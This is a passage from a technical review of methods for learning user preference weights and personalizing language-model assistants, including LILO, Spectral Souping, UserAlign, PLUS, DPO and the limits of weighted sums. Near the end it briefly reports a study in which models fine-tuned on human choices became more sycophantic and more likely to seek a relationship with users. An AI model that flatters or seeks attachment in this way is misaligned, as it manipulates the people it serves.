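| What the simulated person wants | LILO, round 2 | Comparisons, round 2 | LILO, round 8 | Comparisons, round 8 |
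|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes close to an ideal point | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Every outcome high at once | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Every outcome above its threshold | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

On average across all ten problems, one written answer per round could do better than 8 to 16 comparisons, most clearly in the early rounds. In longer runs, the comparison-based methods caught up with LILO and sometimes overtook it.

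These gains probably overstate what ordinary users would get. Another language model played the user, with instructions that described the utility function and listed the outcomes with their exact utilities. Kobalczyk and colleagues wrote the simulated user's opening message themselves. In the first row of the results table, where LILO's advantage is largest, that message gives the coordinates of the ideal point, and in the third row it lists the thresholds. Someone who could state their preferences this precisely would have little need for a system to learn them. The message in the middle row is closer to what people write, since it says only that every metric should be high and that one low metric spoils the result. LILO's advantage in that row shrinks to two or three points.

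On these three problems, the language model labeled about 85% of pairs correctly in the first round and over 90% later. The later figure is close to that of the engineers at Meta, who erred on about 10% of their comparisons, but the language model's errors can be correlated. If it misunderstands one remark, it can get every pair affected by that remark wrong in the same direction. The Gaussian process assumes that errors are independent, so that they tend to cancel out over 64 labels. It would therefore treat a single misreading as dozens of independent answers that agree, and give it high confidence.

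Kobalczyk and colleagues also used LILO to tune four text-generation settings of a language model that summarizes news articles. Two settings controlled the randomness of word choice, and the others set the maximum length and a penalty for repetition. In each of five rounds, the system tried four combinations of settings on three articles, and the simulated reader commented on the summaries. On 20 new articles, LILO's settings did as well as those found by methods that used comparisons or exact utility scores, when those methods received their full amount of feedback. When they received less, LILO improved faster than they did.

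The test shows that the method works when the outcomes are text, but it provides little evidence about personal taste. The simulated reader's utility was a weighted sum of six measures, and it dropped sharply if a summary stopped mid-sentence. Overlap with a reference summary made up 70% of the weight, and readability and conciseness together made up 25%. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave studies with human decision makers to future work.

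## Updating weights during a conversation

LILO refits its model after every round of feedback, but the simulated users in its tests have preferences that stay the same throughout. A real user might want a full explanation of a contract at their desk and a two-line reminder on the train. If an assistant fixed its weights with a questionnaire on the first day, it would give an answer of the wrong length in one of those situations.

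There is a case for treating the weights as an estimate and revising them at every turn, even if the user's tastes never change. Users who fill in a questionnaire have to judge trade-offs before they have seen any outputs, and the system then keeps any mistakes they make. During a conversation, users keep providing evidence with little extra effort when they ask for shorter versions, choose between drafts or complain.

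### Learning and forgetting

The posterior after each turn becomes the prior for the next:

pₙ(w) ∝ pₙ₋₁(w) × P(answer n | w).

The last factor is the likelihood of a single answer, given by the Bradley–Terry model or AMPLe's step rule. If the user's weights stay fixed, updating one answer at a time, in any order, gives the same result as processing all the answers together. The system can therefore delete the conversation and keep only the distribution.

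The estimate can move for two reasons. The weights may be fixed while the system is still learning them, in which case each new answer should matter less than the one before. Or the weights themselves may have changed, in which case the old answers are misleading and the system should stop relying on them. A forgetting factor ρ, between 0 and 1, allows for the second possibility:

pₙ(w) ∝ pₙ₋₁(w)^ρ × P(answer n | w).

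An answer from t turns ago counts ρᵗ as much as a new one. With ρ = 0.9, a long history of answers counts about as much as ten new ones, and with ρ = 1, all answers count equally.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose each turn gives the four-setting assistant a direct but noisy reading of w, the weight on thoroughness, with a standard deviation of 0.2. (Real comparisons are less informative, but this simplifies the arithmetic.) With a flat prior, the estimate is a weighted average of the readings. The user has w = 0.6 for 20 turns and should get setting B. Then w drops to 0.3, and the user should get C.

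| Forgetting factor | Chance of a wrong setting at turn 20, before the change | Turns after the change until the estimate, on average, selects C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 7% | 27 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 8 |
| 0.7 | 23% | 3 |

In this example, ρ = 0.9 looks like a good choice because it cuts the delay from 27 turns to 8 and adds only three points of error, but it looks worse for a user whose preferences never change. By turn 100, that user's chance of a wrong setting is below 0.1% without forgetting, but with ρ = 0.9 it never falls below about 7%.

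A designer can limit this drawback by having the system forget only after a run of surprising answers. If the system gave each of the user's last three answers a 20% chance, the probability of all three is 0.8% under its current estimate, so the user's weights may have changed. The designer can also multiply the formula by p₀(w)^(1−ρ), where p₀ is the distribution of weights among earlier users. Old estimates then fade towards p₀ instead of towards a uniform distribution.

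### Weights that depend on the task

Forgetting works well when a user's weights change permanently, but badly when they switch back and forth. Suppose a user has w = 0.8 at work, where A is best, and w = 0.3 on their phone, where C is best. A system with a long memory averages the two and selects B, which is best in neither place. A system with a short memory has to relearn the weights after every switch. It makes more sense to keep a separate estimate for each kind of task, written as the user's usual weights plus a deviation for that task, so that data from other tasks can inform the estimate for a new one.

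Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, go further and predict weights from the prompt alone. They train a small network on existing comparisons. For each prompt, they take the response that people preferred, score it with every reward model, and turn the scores r₁ to rₖ into a target weight vector:

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/T) / [exp(r₁/T) + … + exp(rₖ/T)].

The constant T controls how strongly the weights favour the highest score. The network learns to predict these target weights for new prompts, and its predictions set the reward for training an assistant. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general requests, this assistant beat GPT-4o's answers 47.3% of the time, versus 41.4% for one trained with equal weights on every prompt. On the harder Arena-Hard, the win rate against an older GPT-4 model rose from 44.2% to 63.5%.

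So prompt-dependent weights can produce a better assistant, but the results don't show that any one person's weights vary. The training data pool many people's choices, and the network gets no information about who is asking. The targets are also a doubtful measure of importance, because they are computed without the rejected response's scores. Suppose both responses score 0.9 on honesty, while the preferred one scores 0.6 on helpfulness and the other 0.2. Only helpfulness can explain the choice, yet with T = 0.3 the formula puts 73% of the weight on honesty.

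Liu and colleagues also argue that the adaptive method's shortfall from the best possible policy goes to zero as training data grow. But their theorem shows only that a lower bound on the shortfall goes to zero, so the shortfall itself could remain large. Predicted weights are still a plausible prior for the first turn of a conversation, before the user has reacted to anything.

Weights can also change within a single response without the system learning anything about the user. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) starts from weights that the user supplies and adjusts them as the text is generated. It estimates a running score, R, for how well the text so far serves each objective, based on how much more probable the text is under the model when the prompt describes that objective. It multiplies each initial weight by exp(−R/τ), where τ here controls how far the weights may move, then rescales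 the weights to sum to one. With equal initial weights, scores of 2 and 1, and τ = 1, the lower-scoring objective's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.73. The user still wants an even balance, so it would be a mistake to store 0.73 in their profile.

### Spectral Souping

For Spectral Souping, Chow and colleagues start from one reference model and train K copies of it before meeting the user, each for a different reward. They call these the base policies. To choose the next token (a word or part of a word), a language model gives every candidate a score called a logit. The personalized model combines these scores:

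logit = (1 − λ₁ − … − λₖ) × reference logit + λ₁ × logit₁ + … + λₖ × logitₖ.

The system uses the user's feedback to fit only the K merge coefficients λ. When the user prefers one response to another, the system calculates, for each base policy, the log-ratio of the chosen response's probability under that policy to its probability under the reference model, and subtracts the same log-ratio for the rejected response. These K differences form a vector Δ. The system models the probability of the user's choice as σ(λ · Δ), so finding λ is ordinary logistic regression. It doesn't need separate reward models because it scores responses using the base policies' probabilities.

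An appendix gives a version that updates after every answer. It describes λ by a Gaussian with mean λₙ and covariance Sₙ, and each answer changes them as follows:

Sₙ⁻¹ = Sₙ₋₁⁻¹ + p(1 − p) Δ Δᵀ,

λₙ = λₙ₋₁ + (1 − p) Sₙ Δ.

Here p is the probability the system assigned to the user's actual choice. The first line adds to the same kind of running total that PReF uses to pick questions. The second line moves λ further when the choice was surprising and when the system was still uncertain.

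Suppose there are two base policies, one for thoroughness and one for brevity, and λ starts at (0, 0) with a variance of 1 for each entry. The user picks a long answer over a short one, with Δ = (2, −1). The predicted probability of this choice was 0.5, and λ moves to (0.44, −0.22). If the user then makes another choice with the same Δ, its predicted probability is 0.75 and λ moves to (0.60, −0.30), a step about a third as large as the first.

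This update has no forgetting factor, so Sₙ can only shrink. The method is designed to learn fixed coefficients and would adapt more and more slowly if a user's preferences changed. A designer could fix this by multiplying Sₙ₋₁⁻¹ by a forgetting factor ρ before each update. Chow and colleagues do not report a separate test of the sequential version.

### Why the coefficients are not the user's weights

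λ has one entry for each base policy and is not the same as the user's trade-off weights. In the example above, one entry is negative, while trade-off weights are never negative. The difference is more obvious in the experiment on text responses, where the responses are scored on four qualities but λ has 30 entries, because there are 30 base policies, each trained on a different random mixture of those qualities.

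Even with one base policy per quality, the two sets of numbers can differ. A policy's score for the next token is the expected reward if that same policy writes the rest of the answer. Suppose an assistant can open its answer in two ways. The first opening can lead to a long essay (thoroughness 1, brevity 0) or a one-line reply (thoroughness 0, brevity 1). The second always leads to a short paragraph that scores 0.6 on both. A user with equal weights values the essay and the one-line reply at 0.5 each and the paragraph at 0.6, so the second opening is better for that user.

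The thoroughness policy nevertheless scores the first opening higher, by 1 to 0.6, because it would go on to write the essay. The brevity policy gives exactly the same scores, because it would go on to write the one-liner. No mixture with positive coefficients can prefer the second opening. The coefficients have to add up to less than zero, even though the user likes both qualities. (For simplicity, this leaves out the penalty that keeps a trained model close to the reference model.)

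A designer can't show λ to the user as sliders, move it to another system, or set it from a description such as "mostly thorough". These limits may not matter to someone who only wants good answers.

The same difference appears in the method's theoretical guarantee. Chow and colleagues assume that every reward is a weighted sum of features that the reference model computes from the text, and that the text depends on only a limited stretch of recent history. If the base policies are also varied enough, a mixture can match the ideal policy for a user exactly. However, their bound on the reward lost by mixing also includes a term for the gap between the user's weights and the sizes of the coefficients, and a penalty for negative coefficients. As they acknowledge, the bound therefore stays above zero even when the mixture can match the ideal policy, and it is too loose for a designer to estimate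 how much a particular user would lose.

Chow and colleagues tested the method on responses to general prompts, on five-turn sessions that refine a prompt for an image generator, and on conversations with a sleep coach. Averaged over the simulated users, it reached 83%, 88% and 72%, respectively, of the performance of a model trained separately for each user. It also beat several earlier ways of mixing policies, including one that averages their parameters.

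In the sleep-coaching experiment, performance dropped sharply with fewer than 13 of the 15 base policies, which suggests that this set was barely large enough. The profiles behind the conversations came from 68 real people, but language models played the clients and judged the coach. Each simulated user kept the same scoring rule throughout, so the experiments measure how quickly the method learns stable preferences and don't test how well it follows changing ones.

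### ParetoChat and requests to explore

A system can also let a user move along the front through conversation without building up an estimate of their weights. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, October 2026) describes such a system at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. The user types a request, a language model turns it into settings for an optimization program, and the program returns a new solution. The settings may be trade-off weights, a target for each objective, a strict order of priority, or limits on how bad an objective may get. The interface shows the settings along with the solution, and the user replies with another request.

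In one test on real data, the task was to assign 349 orders to 284 couriers. The user first asked for a balanced plan, then for the lowest delivery delay, which gave a plan with 144 minutes of delay and 381 minutes of travel to pickups. The user next asked for the shortest travel time to pickups, and the new plan had 368 minutes of delay and 286 minutes of travel. When the user then asked for something in between, the result was 177 minutes of delay and 329 minutes of travel.

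If a Bayesian update treated every request as a statement of preference, this user's preferences would look contradictory. More plausibly, the user was looking at the extremes to find out how much a compromise would give up. ParetoChat treats a request as an instruction for the next solution and uses a separate step to identify comments on solutions already shown. A system that does keep a posterior needs the same distinction, so that "show me the fastest" doesn't count as "I care most about speed".

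ParetoChat can still mistranslate requests. On a second courier problem, the user asked for the lowest delivery delay the program could achieve. The language model repeated the previous weights, 0.8 on delivery delay and 0.1 on each of the other objectives, and returned the same plan. It used a strict order of priority only after two more requests, the second of which named that method.

Ceyhan also compared ParetoChat with two older interactive methods on artificial problems. A language model played the user, with access to a hidden score for every solution it saw. With ParetoChat, this simulated user looked at about six solutions on average, compared with roughly 9 to 25 with the other methods. ParetoChat's final choices were competitive when the hidden score was a weighted sum, but on average they were the worst of the three when it was curved. Longer conversations helped; on problems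 with three objectives and a weighted-sum score, asking for at least 15 rounds raised the number of runs that found the best solution from 1 in 30 to 9 in 30. A real user would have no hidden score and might well stop sooner.

### Profiles in words

A third option is to update a written profile. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents PersonalAgent, in which a language model reads the current profile and the new message at each turn, then writes a revised profile. The profile template has 11 categories of preference with over 300 subcategories. If the profile contains nothing relevant to a request, the system can ask the user.

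This has the same form as the recursive Bayesian update, except that the system passes on a single best guess instead of a distribution. That saves a lot of text, but at the next turn the system can't distinguish a well-supported entry from a lucky guess, and it no longer has the original messages to check. A designer could store the number of supporting remarks beside each entry. To use the profile with an assistant that takes weights, the system would also have to translate it into numbers, which has the same problems as translating any other description.

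With about 3,000 tokens of irrelevant dialogue inserted into the test conversations, PersonalAgent identified the relevant preference 78.8% of the time. The best alternative scored 74.0%, and the same language model without special training scored 61.9%. On conversations that lacked the information needed for the user's request, PersonalAgent scored 68.4% and the best alternative 54.2%. This second comparison somewhat favours PersonalAgent, because Zhang and colleagues had trained it on other conversations from the same collection.

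### Silence, complaints and what the system shows

Most turns in a conversation contain no explicit feedback. A user who doesn't complain may be satisfied, or may not think it's worth the trouble. Suppose someone objects to 20% of the answers that are too long for them and to 2% of the others. One complaint multiplies the odds that the answers are too long by ten. One silent turn multiplies the odds that they are fine by only about 1.2 (0.98 divided by 0.80), so it takes about 11 silent turns to cancel a single complaint. If a user never complains, their silence is no evidence either way. A system should give silence very little weight until it has seen how often this person objects.

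Complaints are stronger evidence, but they may apply to only one answer. Suppose setting B has an average brevity of 0.6, but the assistant uses it and produces a rambling answer that scores 0.2. "Too long" is then evidence that the user wants more brevity than 0.2, which B usually provides, so it is no reason to leave B. The update should use the answer's own score, as with the utility models in the previous section. The user may also be in a hurry, so the assistant can shorten the current answer immediately but change its lasting estimate only a little unless the complaint recurs. If the difference matters, it can ask whether the user wants shorter answers from now on.

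The system's own outputs also limit what it can learn. An assistant that has settled on C shows only brief answers, so its user can't show a preference for A. When the user chooses between pairs, the selection of pairs doesn't bias the Bayesian posterior as long as the system picks each pair using only earlier answers and the likelihood refers to the pair actually shown. The posterior stays wide for trade-offs the system hasn't tested. Thompson sampling, which draws a new weight vector at each turn, can add variety. It varies the weights more when the estimate is uncertain, but some answers will suit the user less well.

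Updating weights is harder when an output changes what the user wants. Ceyhan cites a 1997 review by Pekka Korhonen and Jyrki Wallenius, who reported that the solution people choose may depend on where they start and which alternatives they see along the way. If so, two conversations with the same person could produce different weights, with both estimates accurate at the time. A developer can check for this by starting some conversations from a different setting and seeing whether people still choose the same solution.

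### Do people's weights really change?

In the same review, Korhonen and Wallenius reported from their own experience and experiments with people that decision makers return to options they had discarded, make mistakes, and gradually learn preferences they didn't have at the beginning. This is the best human evidence for revising an estimate during a search. But those people were choosing among plans, and discovering what you want over an hour is different from having a settled taste that drifts over months.

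None of the studies of the newer systems measures the same person's weights on two tasks or at two dates, and Eldagla and colleagues' results on text are a further reason for caution. If a person's fitted weights predict their choices no better than the population average, a system that tracks small changes in those weights will mostly follow noise. Their result could also come from fitting only one set of weights per person, since someone who wants long answers for work and short ones for everything else would look average on that measure.

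An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would ask the same people to compare similar pairs of answers on several tasks, and to do so again some weeks later. They would repeat a few pairs within each session to measure ordinary inconsistency. They would then fit three models, with separate weights for each person, each person and task, or each person and date, and test which best predicts new choices. If one set of weights per person predicts as well as the others, ρ should be close to 1. If separate weights for each task predict best, the system needs to recognize the task, and forgetting would only discard useful answers.

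## Personalizing from the same feedback without estimating weights

A person's fitted weights may predict their choices no better than the average weights across all users, so a developer might ask why a system should estimate them at all. Users want good answers and have no use for the weights themselves. A developer can use the same choices to pick a response, retrain the model or write a description of the user without computing a trade-off weight.

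### What a weight vector leaves out

Suppose a user of the four-setting assistant cares only about whether an answer contains a worked example, which neither thoroughness nor brevity measures. If two answers have the same scores on both dimensions, Δr is zero and the Bradley–Terry model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, whatever w is. The posterior over w therefore stays the same no matter how many times the user picks the answer with the example.

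The estimate can also go wrong if the missing quality tends to accompany a measured one. Suppose the user compares answers that score like settings A and C, only one answer in each pair has an example, and that answer is the longer one 90% of the time. A user who always picks the answer with an example, regardless of length, will then pick the longer answer 90% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the best-fitting weight is 0.71, so the assistant selects A and the user gets long answers that may not contain an example. More comparisons of this kind would make the system more confident in that weight without correcting it.

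Some methods also lose information about the listed dimensions. Shen and colleagues rescale the score differences in each comparison so that the largest is 1, which makes a slight difference between two answers look the same as a large one.

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) make a general version of this argument in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They argue that representing users by vectors or linear weights makes personalization less powerful and harder to interpret, and they represent users by text instead.

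### UserAlign

UserAlign, a method by Pădurean and colleagues, handles one request at a time and uses the user's choices to pick from a fixed pool of responses. In most tests, a generative model wrote half the pool from the request alone. For the other half, it listed interests that someone making the request might have and wrote one response for each.

Each response y has an embedding φ(y), with 64 numbers for text and 512 for images. UserAlign assumes that the user's taste is an unknown vector θ of the same length, and that the response is worth θ · φ(y) to them. So UserAlign does estimate a vector, but it can respond to any quality that the embedding reflects, including ones no developer listed. Each round has five steps:

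1. Find θ̂, the taste that makes the user's answers so far most likely.
2. Keep only the tastes that agree with every answer so far.
3. Make the best response under θ̂ the leader.
4. For every other response, find the largest advantage over the leader that any remaining taste would give it. The response with the largest advantage becomes the challenger.
5. If that advantage is no more than a threshold ε, return the leader. Otherwise, ask the user to choose between the two and start another round.

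For example, suppose the pool has four dinner suggestions, scored on spiciness and how plant-based they are: a chickpea curry at (1, 1), chicken fajitas at (1, −1), a mushroom risotto at (−1, 1) and a steak at (−1, −1). If the risotto is the first leader, the fajitas are the challenger because they are farthest from it. A user who picks the risotto must have θ₂ ≥ θ₁. The curry and the steak now tie as challengers. Suppose UserAlign shows the curry and the user picks it, so θ₁ ≥ 0. Both entries of θ are then at least zero, so no dish ranks above the curry under any remaining taste. UserAlign returns the curry after two questions, without ever showing the steak.

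### The guarantee and the number of questions

The guarantee applies to a more cautious version, which assumes that users choose noisily. It keeps all tastes whose negative log-likelihood is within some margin of the lowest, rather than only those that agree with every answer. Pădurean and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this version returns a response within ε of the best in the pool. The margin is wide enough to keep the user's true taste in the set with that probability. While the true taste is in the set, the procedure won't stop if another response beats the leader by more than ε under that taste, because step 4 would detect the advantage. They also prove an upper bound on the number of questions.

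The margin is far too wide to be practical. With 64 coordinates it is at least 640, while one answer can raise a taste's negative log-likelihood by at most about 3.05. The cautious version therefore can't rule out any taste in the first 200 questions. In the tests with ε at 0.5 or below, it always ran to the limit of 199 questions.

The practical version has no such guarantee, because it treats every answer as error-free. If the user errs in one comparison out of ten, a favourite that appears in five comparisons survives all of them only 59% of the time. When contradictory answers rule out every taste, UserAlign falls back on θ̂. Pădurean and colleagues defend the noise-free assumption for short sessions about a single task, where people usually have clear preferences.

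In the main simulations, GPT-4o-mini played users based on short persona descriptions. The table shows the average number of questions and how often the simulated user preferred the final response to the model's default one.

| Task | Pool | Questions, ε = 0 | Win rate | Questions, ε = 0.5 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner suggestions | 20 | 19.1 | 98.7% | 11.4 | 100% |
| Travel suggestions | 20 | 20.7 | 100% | 11.6 | 94.7% |
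| Questions from several fields | 20 | 21.1 | 96.3% | 5.0 | 84.8% |
| Images | 40 | 49.3 | 94.7% | 34.1 | 86.0% |

With ε = 0, UserAlign needs at least as many questions as a simple knockout. If the winner of each comparison is compared with the next response, a consistent user finds their favourite among 20 responses after 19 comparisons, and among 40 after 39. In the dinner example, UserAlign could rule out the steak without showing it because there were only two coordinates. But with 64 coordinates, some θ generally produces any given ranking of 20 responses, so UserAlign can't rule out a response until it has lost a comparison, and the savings come from stopping early.

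The geometry helps more with larger pools. After 20 questions, UserAlign's choice from 1,000 dinner suggestions beat the default 96.7% of the time, compared with 82.7% when the questions were random.

Pădurean and colleagues also recruited 960 people, half of whom followed their own tastes while the rest played a persona. In the first group, the dinner suggestion selected after ten questions beat the default 85.8% of the time, compared with 76.7% when the questions were random. For images, the corresponding rates after 20 questions were 82.4% and 79.2%. With 120 sessions per method, the dinner gap is suggestive and the image gap is well within the noise. A random response from the pool beat the default less than 45% of the time in both tasks, so selection clearly helped. But, as in the PReF test with volunteers, part of the gain may come from tastes that most people share.

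### Reranking and fine-tuning

UserAlign starts from scratch at every request. A developer can instead use a user's choices to fit a reward model to that user, draw several responses to each new request, and return the one with the highest score. This is called reranking, or best-of-N sampling. Shen and colleagues drew eight responses in their comparison, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) used 16 to test personalized reward models. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used up to 64. Its personalized ranker improved with more responses on all nine datasets, but on four the gains levelled off at around 16 to 32.

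Reranking can only choose from the responses the model generates. If one response in 20 suits the user, a batch of eight contains a suitable one 34% of the time, and a batch of 64 does 96% of the time. Reranking for someone with unusual tastes therefore requires many responses to every request.

Fine-tuning changes what the model writes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this without a separate reward model, by minimizing

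−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻))])

over the user's own pairs. Here y⁺ is the response the user chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. π is a response's probability under the model in training, π_ref is its probability under the original model, and β controls how closely the new model stays to the original. The loss contains no reward dimensions, so the model can learn from any pattern in the choices.

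Developers usually train a small correction to the model's parameters, called an adapter, for each user so that they don't have to store a whole model per user. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026) gives an example in which an adapter with 12,288 numbers modifies a matrix with 589,824. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) examines an arrangement in which each user's adapter is trained separately and then used for all of that user's requests.

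Other methods avoid the separate run. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) trains a network to infer a compact numerical representation from a few of a user's interactions, and the system generates the adapter from that representation. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of DPO that places ten learned vectors per user in front of the prompt. These vectors are a weighted combination of components that all users share, so this fine-tuning also estimates weights, although the components have no names.

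### PLUS

PLUS (Preference Learning Using Summarization), which Nam and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, represents the user with a short text summary, z. A language model, the summarizer, writes z from the user's past choices or conversations. A reward model then takes z and two responses and predicts which response the user prefers.

The two models train in alternation. The reward model learns to predict choices from the current summaries, and the summarizer then receives a reward of

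log σ(r(chosen | z) − r(rejected | z)),

where r is the reward model's score. The summarizer therefore learns to write whatever helps the reward model predict correctly. For a user who liked to talk about cats, one summary from an untrained model said that the user prefers short, factual information. After training, the summary said that the user wants information about cats and not dogs.

Nam and colleagues report that PLUS improves the reward model's accuracy by 11% to 77% over a single shared model. The largest gain comes from a dataset where half the users prefer cats and half prefer dogs, so a shared model can do no better than chance. With simulated users who each valued some of four qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness, accuracy rose from about 56% to 62%. For real people in PRISM, it rose from 59.8% to 62.9%, but all the personalized reward models did poorly on people outside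 the training data.

The summaries also work as prompts for other models. With a PLUS summary in its prompt, GPT-4o wrote responses that beat its default ones 72% of the time, although the judge was a reward model, not the users.

These results don't establish that text preserves information about users that weights lose. Nam and colleagues compared PLUS with a method that represents each user by 512 numbers, but not with weights on named qualities. In two of their datasets, the simulated users cared only about such qualities.

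### What each method gives up

| Method | On the next request | Main cost | Can the user read and edit it? | Measure of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserAlign | Starts again | New pool and questions per request | No | Yes, within one request |
| Reranking | Reuses the reward model | Several drafts per request | No | Not by default |
| DPO on one user's pairs | Reuses the adapter | Training run per user | No | Not by default |
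| PLUS | Reuses the summary | Writing a summary per user | Yes | No |
| Weights on named dimensions | Reuses the weights | Small calculation per user | Yes | Yes, with a posterior |

The first advantage of weights is that they can be reused. If a system learns from news summaries that a user values brevity, it can apply this to recipes too, provided the user wants the same balance in both. UserAlign doesn't need that assumption, but the user has to answer new questions for every request. Pădurean and colleagues suggest using choices from earlier requests to reduce this burden.

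Shen and colleagues point out that each new user requires only one statistical fit and one merge. But they first had to train 29 models for radiology summaries, 21 for image captions and 16 for stories. If every training run used the same compute, merging for radiology would use less in total than running DPO for each user only after 29 users. A DPO run on 100 pairs is probably much shorter than one of their training runs, so the real number of users is likely higher.

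Named weights are easy to show to a user, though few people would want to adjust 29 of them. PLUS summaries are also readable, and Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit them. But a developer can measure in advance the effect of changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.6, while the effect of an edited sentence depends on how the model interprets it.

The posterior gives a measure of uncertainty that an adapter or a summary lacks. Shen and colleagues tested theirs in simulations that matched its assumptions. Its 90% intervals for the ratio of the weights to the choice noise contained the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. But intervals from the prior alone had similar coverage and width, so the answers had barely narrowed them. A posterior also doesn't reveal when a dimension is missing, so for the user who wants worked examples, it would concentrate around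 0.71.

Defenders of weights can reply that a developer who notices such a gap can add a dimension, and that a short list is a sensible restriction when data are scarce. A hundred two-way answers contain at most 100 bits of information, which is very little for fitting thousands of adapter parameters. Unrestricted training can also teach a model habits that people reward in the moment. In an experiment with 530 people, Kirk and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on human choices were more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user than models without that training. A developer can leave flattery off a list of reward dimensions, although a reward model for helpfulness may still favour it. However, the restriction can also limit how well outputs suit the user. After 100 comparisons, Shen and colleagues' simulated users preferred DPO's outputs to those of the merged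 models on all three tasks.

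## Whether a weight vector can reach the point a user prefers

Even if a user answers every comparison carefully and a system fits the answers well, the output can still be wrong for that user. Their favourite point on the front may be unsupported, meaning that no set of trade-off weights makes it the best point. Their values may not be a weighted sum, in which case no weights describe them. Or the weights may be right, but the system may respond to them badly. These problems are easy to confuse, and each has a different remedy.

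### A setting that no weights select

Setting D of the four-setting assistant, with 0.48 on thoroughness and 0.74 on brevity, lies on the front but never has the highest weighted sum. The point 45% of the way along a straight line from C (0.3, 0.9) to B (0.7, 0.6) has the same thoroughness as D and a brevity of 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.765. D is 0.025 below the line, so B or C has a higher weighted sum than D whatever the weights.

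Because of that small gap, no w makes D the top choice. For any w, the weighted sum at this point on the line is 0.45 U(B) + 0.55 U(C), which can't exceed the higher of U(B) and U(C). D is as thorough as the point on the line but less brief, so if brevity has any weight, D's weighted sum is lower than the point's, and at least one of B and C scores higher than D. If brevity has no weight, B scores higher than D because it is more thorough.

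Some users still prefer D. For example, a user might require a brevity of at least 0.7 and then want as much thoroughness as possible. A and B fall below that threshold, and D is more thorough than C (0.48 versus 0.3). No w fits this user's choices of D over both B and C, as with the earlier user who wanted a fixed ratio of thoroughness to brevity.

*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) states the general rule that every point on the front is best for some weights if the set of all attainable outcomes, together with everything worse than them, is convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If we picture the weights as the slope of a ruler laid against the front, the ruler can touch every point of a front that bulges outward, but not the bottom of a dent. Frommann (2026),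 in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, cites a 1997 paper by Indraneel Das and John Dennis for this limit. Emmerich and Deutz show that weighted sums find only the two ends of a front that sags inward along its whole length.

In a study of programs that design load-bearing structures, De Weer and colleagues found that the overall front consisted of segments from several local fronts. The joins between segments could leave dents and gaps. An assistant's front might have similar joins, for example between answers in prose and answers in bullet points, even if the trade-off within each format is smooth.

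### Users whom a dent doesn't affect

A user whose values really are a weighted sum never wants an unsupported point, because some other point always has a higher sum. A dent in the front therefore doesn't prevent a weight vector from reaching the point that user prefers.

A user with different values may also be unaffected. Suppose the threshold for brevity is 0.6 instead of 0.7. The user then ranks B first, D second, C third and A last. A weighted sum with w = 0.5 gives the same ranking, with values of 0.65, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.55. A system that fits weights to this user's choices will select B and find no contradiction in them.

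But the weights then only locate B among these four settings and don't describe what the user values. If the developer adds a setting that scores 0.85 on thoroughness and 0.55 on brevity, its weighted sum at w = 0.5 is 0.70, so the system switches to it, even though the user would reject it for being too long.

A developer can look for such users by asking them to compare an unsupported setting, D, with each of its neighbours on the front, B and C, because no weighted sum ranks D above both. One pair of answers is weak evidence, though. With τ = 0.1 and w = 3/7, a user with a true weighted sum still picks D in both comparisons about 22% of the time, because the three settings are so close in value. The system would need several pairs of answers before dropping the weighted sum.

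### Does randomizing remove the problem?

Defenders of weighted sums can reasonably reply that an assistant doesn't have to use the same setting every time. Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, define a policy's value as its expected total reward over random choices and starting situations, so a policy may choose between settings at random. If the assistant uses B 45% of the time and C 55% of the time, its average outcome is (0.48, 0.765), which dominates D. The developer can reach any point on the line between two settings by changing the odds. The set of attainable averages is then convex, D is no longer on the front, and every point that remains is supported.

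This is correct for averages, but a person reads one answer at a time. Assume every answer scores exactly its setting's average. Each time the coin selects B, the user with the 0.7 threshold gets an answer that is too long, and short answers at other times don't make up for it. For example, let an answer's utility be its thoroughness if its brevity is at least 0.7, and zero otherwise.

| Policy | Average outcome | Utility of the average outcome | Average utility of the answers |
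|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | (0.30, 0.90) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Always D | (0.48, 0.74) | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| B 45%, C 55% | (0.48, 0.765) | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| B two thirds, C one third | (0.57, 0.70) | 0.57 | 0.10 |

The last policy is the best if we judge policies by their average outcome, but the worst if we judge them by the average utility of their answers, in which case D is the best. A company that has to keep the average length of a million answers within a limit should care about the average outcome. Someone reading on a phone should care about the utility of each answer, and randomizing can never help that person, because an average of utilities can't exceed the highest of them.

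Weights also can't specify a particular mixture. B, C and all their mixtures have the same weighted sum when w = 3/7. At any other w, either B or C alone has a higher sum than any mixture of them. The theorem guarantees only that each point on the front ties for best at some weights, so a user who wanted B exactly 45% of the time would have to say so separately. In practice, training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which breaks the tie. The mixture then depends partly on how often the original model wrote each kind of answer, which doesn't depend on the user's preferences.

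### Other ways to specify a point

One way to reach D is to keep the weights but change the formula. The Chebyshev distance, a relative of the Chebyshev utility, multiplies an outcome's shortfall from an ideal point on each dimension by a weight and takes the largest result. The setting with the smallest distance is best. Emmerich and Deutz note that this rule can also reach every point on the front, including those in a dent. With an ideal point of (1, 1) and weight v on thoroughness, the four settings divide the range of v as follows.

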